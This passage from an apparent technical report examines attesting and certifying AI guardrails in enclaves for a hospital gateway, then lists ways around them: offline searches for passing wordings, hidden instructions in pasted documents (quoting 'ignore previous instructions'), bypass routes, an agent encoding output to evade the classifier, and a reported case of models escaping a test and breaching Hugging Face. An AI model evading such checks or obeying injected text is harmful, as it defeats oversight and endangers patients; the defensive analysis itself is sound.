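Anyone who copies the design should also check what the enclave signs. According to the text, the signature covers the score, but the published pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would let a vendor publish any score beside a genuine attestation.

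#### Other properties

The same method can attest to more than test scores. *Laminator* (Duddu, Jarvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel SGX to attest to facts about a model, such as the data and settings used to train it. Everything has to fit inside a single SGX enclave, which rules out large language models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

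They had to deal with training data too large for protected memory. The program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and somebody could alter a record between reads. An ordinary hash would also change with the order. Their system instead hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the results:

D = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Here dᵢ is record number i, h turns a record into a large number, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field, so that D keeps a fixed size. The factors can be multiplied in any order, and including the record's number exposes any swap. Calculating D made two dataset operations take about 60 and 74 per cent longer. When the data fitted into protected memory, one ordinary hash was enough and added less than half a per cent to the running time. A certifier's few thousand test messages fit easily into protected memory.

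The attestation for a test covers the model, the tokenizer, the test data, the resulting score and the GPU's own report. For a guardrail, it must also cover the prompts and policy file.

A vendor could also attest to fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a general model into a classifier. The researchers did this with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A certifier would then not have to trust the vendor about which data was used, although someone would still have to check that data for poisoned examples.

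### Ways past a certified guardrail

#### The classifier makes mistakes

Llama Guard's error rates would cause much more trouble on a ward than in a benchmark. In the test, it wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of the safe messages. Suppose the hospital sends 5,000 messages a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and the error rates stay the same. The classifier would stop about five of the dangerous messages and block about 550 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred blocked messages would be dangerous. Staff would soon ask for a higher score threshold for blocking messages.

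A classifier built for dosing questions should do better. Jin and colleagues advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers recognise as best practice, since few users can judge a guardrail themselves. The certifier makes that judgement for the hospital, so the certifier has to measure and publish the error rates for the hospital's use.

#### Someone searches for messages that pass

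The guardrail has to be open source for users to work out its measurement. A dishonest developer can therefore run a copy at home and try wordings until one gets through. If each rewording had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Real attempts aren't independent because a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so the true figure could well be higher. The developer then uses the successful wording in the attested service, and the proof is genuine. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a financial news agent misleads its users this way.

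The hosting company can have the vendor encrypt the classifier's weights, so that nobody can run a private copy to search for wordings that get past it. This makes the search harder because each attempt has to go through the gateway, where measured software can count blocked messages and report a sudden rise. People will still find wordings that work, so the certifier has to rerun its tests as researchers publish new ones.

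The person who sends a message may not know what is in it. For example, a nurse could paste in a referral letter that contains invisible instructions to the model. For grant applications, Bicakci proposes a cleaning step that removes hidden text and zero-width characters, flags phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and records every change for auditors. That design runs the step outside the TEE, but the hospital gateway should run it inside, where an administrator can't switch it off.

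#### Traffic goes around it

On Telegram, users get a proof only when the agent offers one or they ask. A developer could run two copies of an agent, one without a guardrail, and send only the users who ask for a proof to the protected copy. To guard against this, users would have to reject every answer that comes without a proof.

Another weakness of the Telegram version is that its signed hash covers the answer but not the question. An agent could obtain a proof for "Yes, that dose is safe" in reply to a question about an adult, then show it as the reply to a question about a child. The hash should also cover the question, because the guardrail's verdict depends on both.

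The general remedy is to measure a wrapper that carries all the agent's traffic and block every other route. Jin and colleagues do this by making their proxy the only language model that the agent can reach. The hosting company can do the equivalent by accepting connections only from the measured software on the gateway. The company can't stop the hospital from buying a second model from another supplier and using it without a filter.

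#### The agent interferes

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the unmeasured agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands there, the agent could bypass the guardrail. For example, it might have the model write an answer in an encoding the guardrail doesn't recognise, then decode the answer and ask the enclave's attestation program to sign the plain text.

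Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompt text, and no executable code, from the developer after it starts. Running the agent in a separate sandbox would also help. Neither measure stops an attacker from hijacking the agent through the text it reads. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe an agent that obeys instructions hidden in its input and copies out a database, even though its enclave runs the approved code, its credentials are valid, and every cryptographic check passes. They doubt that cryptography can ever prove an agent's intent. The practical answer is to limit what the agent can do. If the hospital's model can only suggest pharmacy orders and a pharmacist has to place them, a hijacked model can do much less harm.

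### Does runtime evidence close the gap?

OPAQUE's TRACE format, which the company contributed to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, records what software does while it runs. OPAQUE's announcement cited an incident from that summer in which, by its account, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced, and the models found an unexpected way out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE concluded that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force, and presented TRACE as a way to provide that evidence.

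The idea that running software needs its own evidence is sound. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment, also treats the state of the running kernel and applications as a separate layer, above the hardware and the software image. The sample record on the project page of *TRACE v0.1* shows what TRACE adds:

| Field | What a valid record can establish | What it leaves open |
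|---|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Which model the record names | Who measured it, if the model runs on a provider's servers |
| Policy hash and enforcement mode | Which rules applied, and whether the software was enforcing them | Whether the rules forbid the harmful action |
| Hash and number of tool calls | That nobody has edited the list of calls since | Calls that took another route |
| Verifier's verdict | That a named verifier approved the machine | Whether that verifier checked the right things |

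The sample record names a Claude model from Anthropic and gives a digest of its weights. A customer who reaches such a model over the internet doesn't have the weights to hash, so the digest would have to come from Anthropic.

The project's reference software, *cMCP*, runs checks inside a TEE on each tool call that an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it can allow a call, block it or remove part of it. The attestation covers the policy, so an administrator can't swap in a looser one without being detected. For the hospital, attesting the policy would reveal a classifier that somebody had switched from blocking messages to only logging them.

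Attestation would have helped OpenAI less. The company had deliberately reduced the safeguards, so an accurate record would have shown the reduced policy in force, as planned. The models then left by a route nobody had foreseen, and a checkpoint records only what passes through it. A list of approved tool calls could have been complete and correct without including that route.

Khare, who develops a tool for recording agents' sessions, also says that records from such tools can be intact but incomplete. An individual draft submitted to the IETF sets a stricter standard, requiring that anyone reading the evidence be able to detect omissions. An operator can approach that standard only by closing every route except the one through the checkpoint. This is ordinary containment, and it would have protected Hugging Face with or without a signed record.

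TRACE could still have helped afterwards by giving Hugging Face and outside investigators a list of tool calls that OpenAI could not have rewritten. An alarm that read the records as they arrived might also have gone off early. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* aptly compares the format to a receipt.

The project page also labels version 0.1 of the format a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways. According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*, technical work will take place at the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. No one outside the project seems to have tested TRACE yet against an agent that is trying to escape. The hosting company could use TRACE to log which policy each gateway enforced, but it should not relax any of its other controls as a result.

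### What a certifier would have to test

If a registry entry lists only hashes, the verifier can confirm only that the files are unaltered. For certification to show more than that, the certifier has to run tests whose results a hospital could use to choose between two classifiers.

**Missed messages.** The certifier needs to test the classifier on enough dangerous messages to support its claimed miss rate. If the classifier misses none of n test messages, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Zero misses in 300 messages supports a claim of under 1 per cent, and zero in 3,000 supports under 0.1 per cent. If half of those 3,000 are in English and half in German, the limit for each language is 0.2 per cent, because each has only 1,500 messages. These limits hold only for messages similar to those in the test. ToxicChat has been public since 2023 and a vendor may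 have trained on it, so the certifier should write its own messages and keep them secret.

The false alarm rate needs to come from a test on ordinary ward messages, because dangerous messages are much more common in a benchmark than in a hospital. Without this rate, a vendor can pass the first test by blocking almost everything.

To test resistance to deliberate attacks, testers should have everything the hospital's administrator has, including the gateway, its documentation and, if the vendor doesn't encrypt them, the weights. The certificate should state how many hours they spent and how many attempts they needed to get a dangerous message through, because "resisted attack" means little if the testers gave up after an afternoon.

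Testers should send messages through the whole finished gateway and deliberately break parts of it to see what happens to a question if the classifier crashes or exceeds the time limit. They should test long messages with particular care. Schnabl and colleagues skipped prompts that were too long for their model, which is harmless in a benchmark, but a gateway that skips the check and forwards a 40-page patient record lets unchecked text reach the model. The testers should also look for any network route to the model that bypasses the gateway.

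A test result covers only the attacks known on the day of the test, so the certifier would need to repeat the test as new attacks appear. If it reran 3,000 messages of 200 tokens each every month, each run would take almost four days and cost about $35 on the slow enclave that Schnabl and colleagues used, or take about 50 minutes on a GPU. Paying people to write new attacks would cost far more than the computing.

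Each result belongs in the registry entry, with its date and the number of messages tested. For example, an entry might record that version 4.3 with policy file 7 missed none of 3,000 dangerous dosing messages, wrongly blocked 40 of 10,000 ordinary ones, and withstood 200 hours of attacks by testers who had the weights. If later attacks succeed, the certifier changes the entry to "withdrawn", and every gateway with those files fails step 9 once its verifier has loaded the new list.
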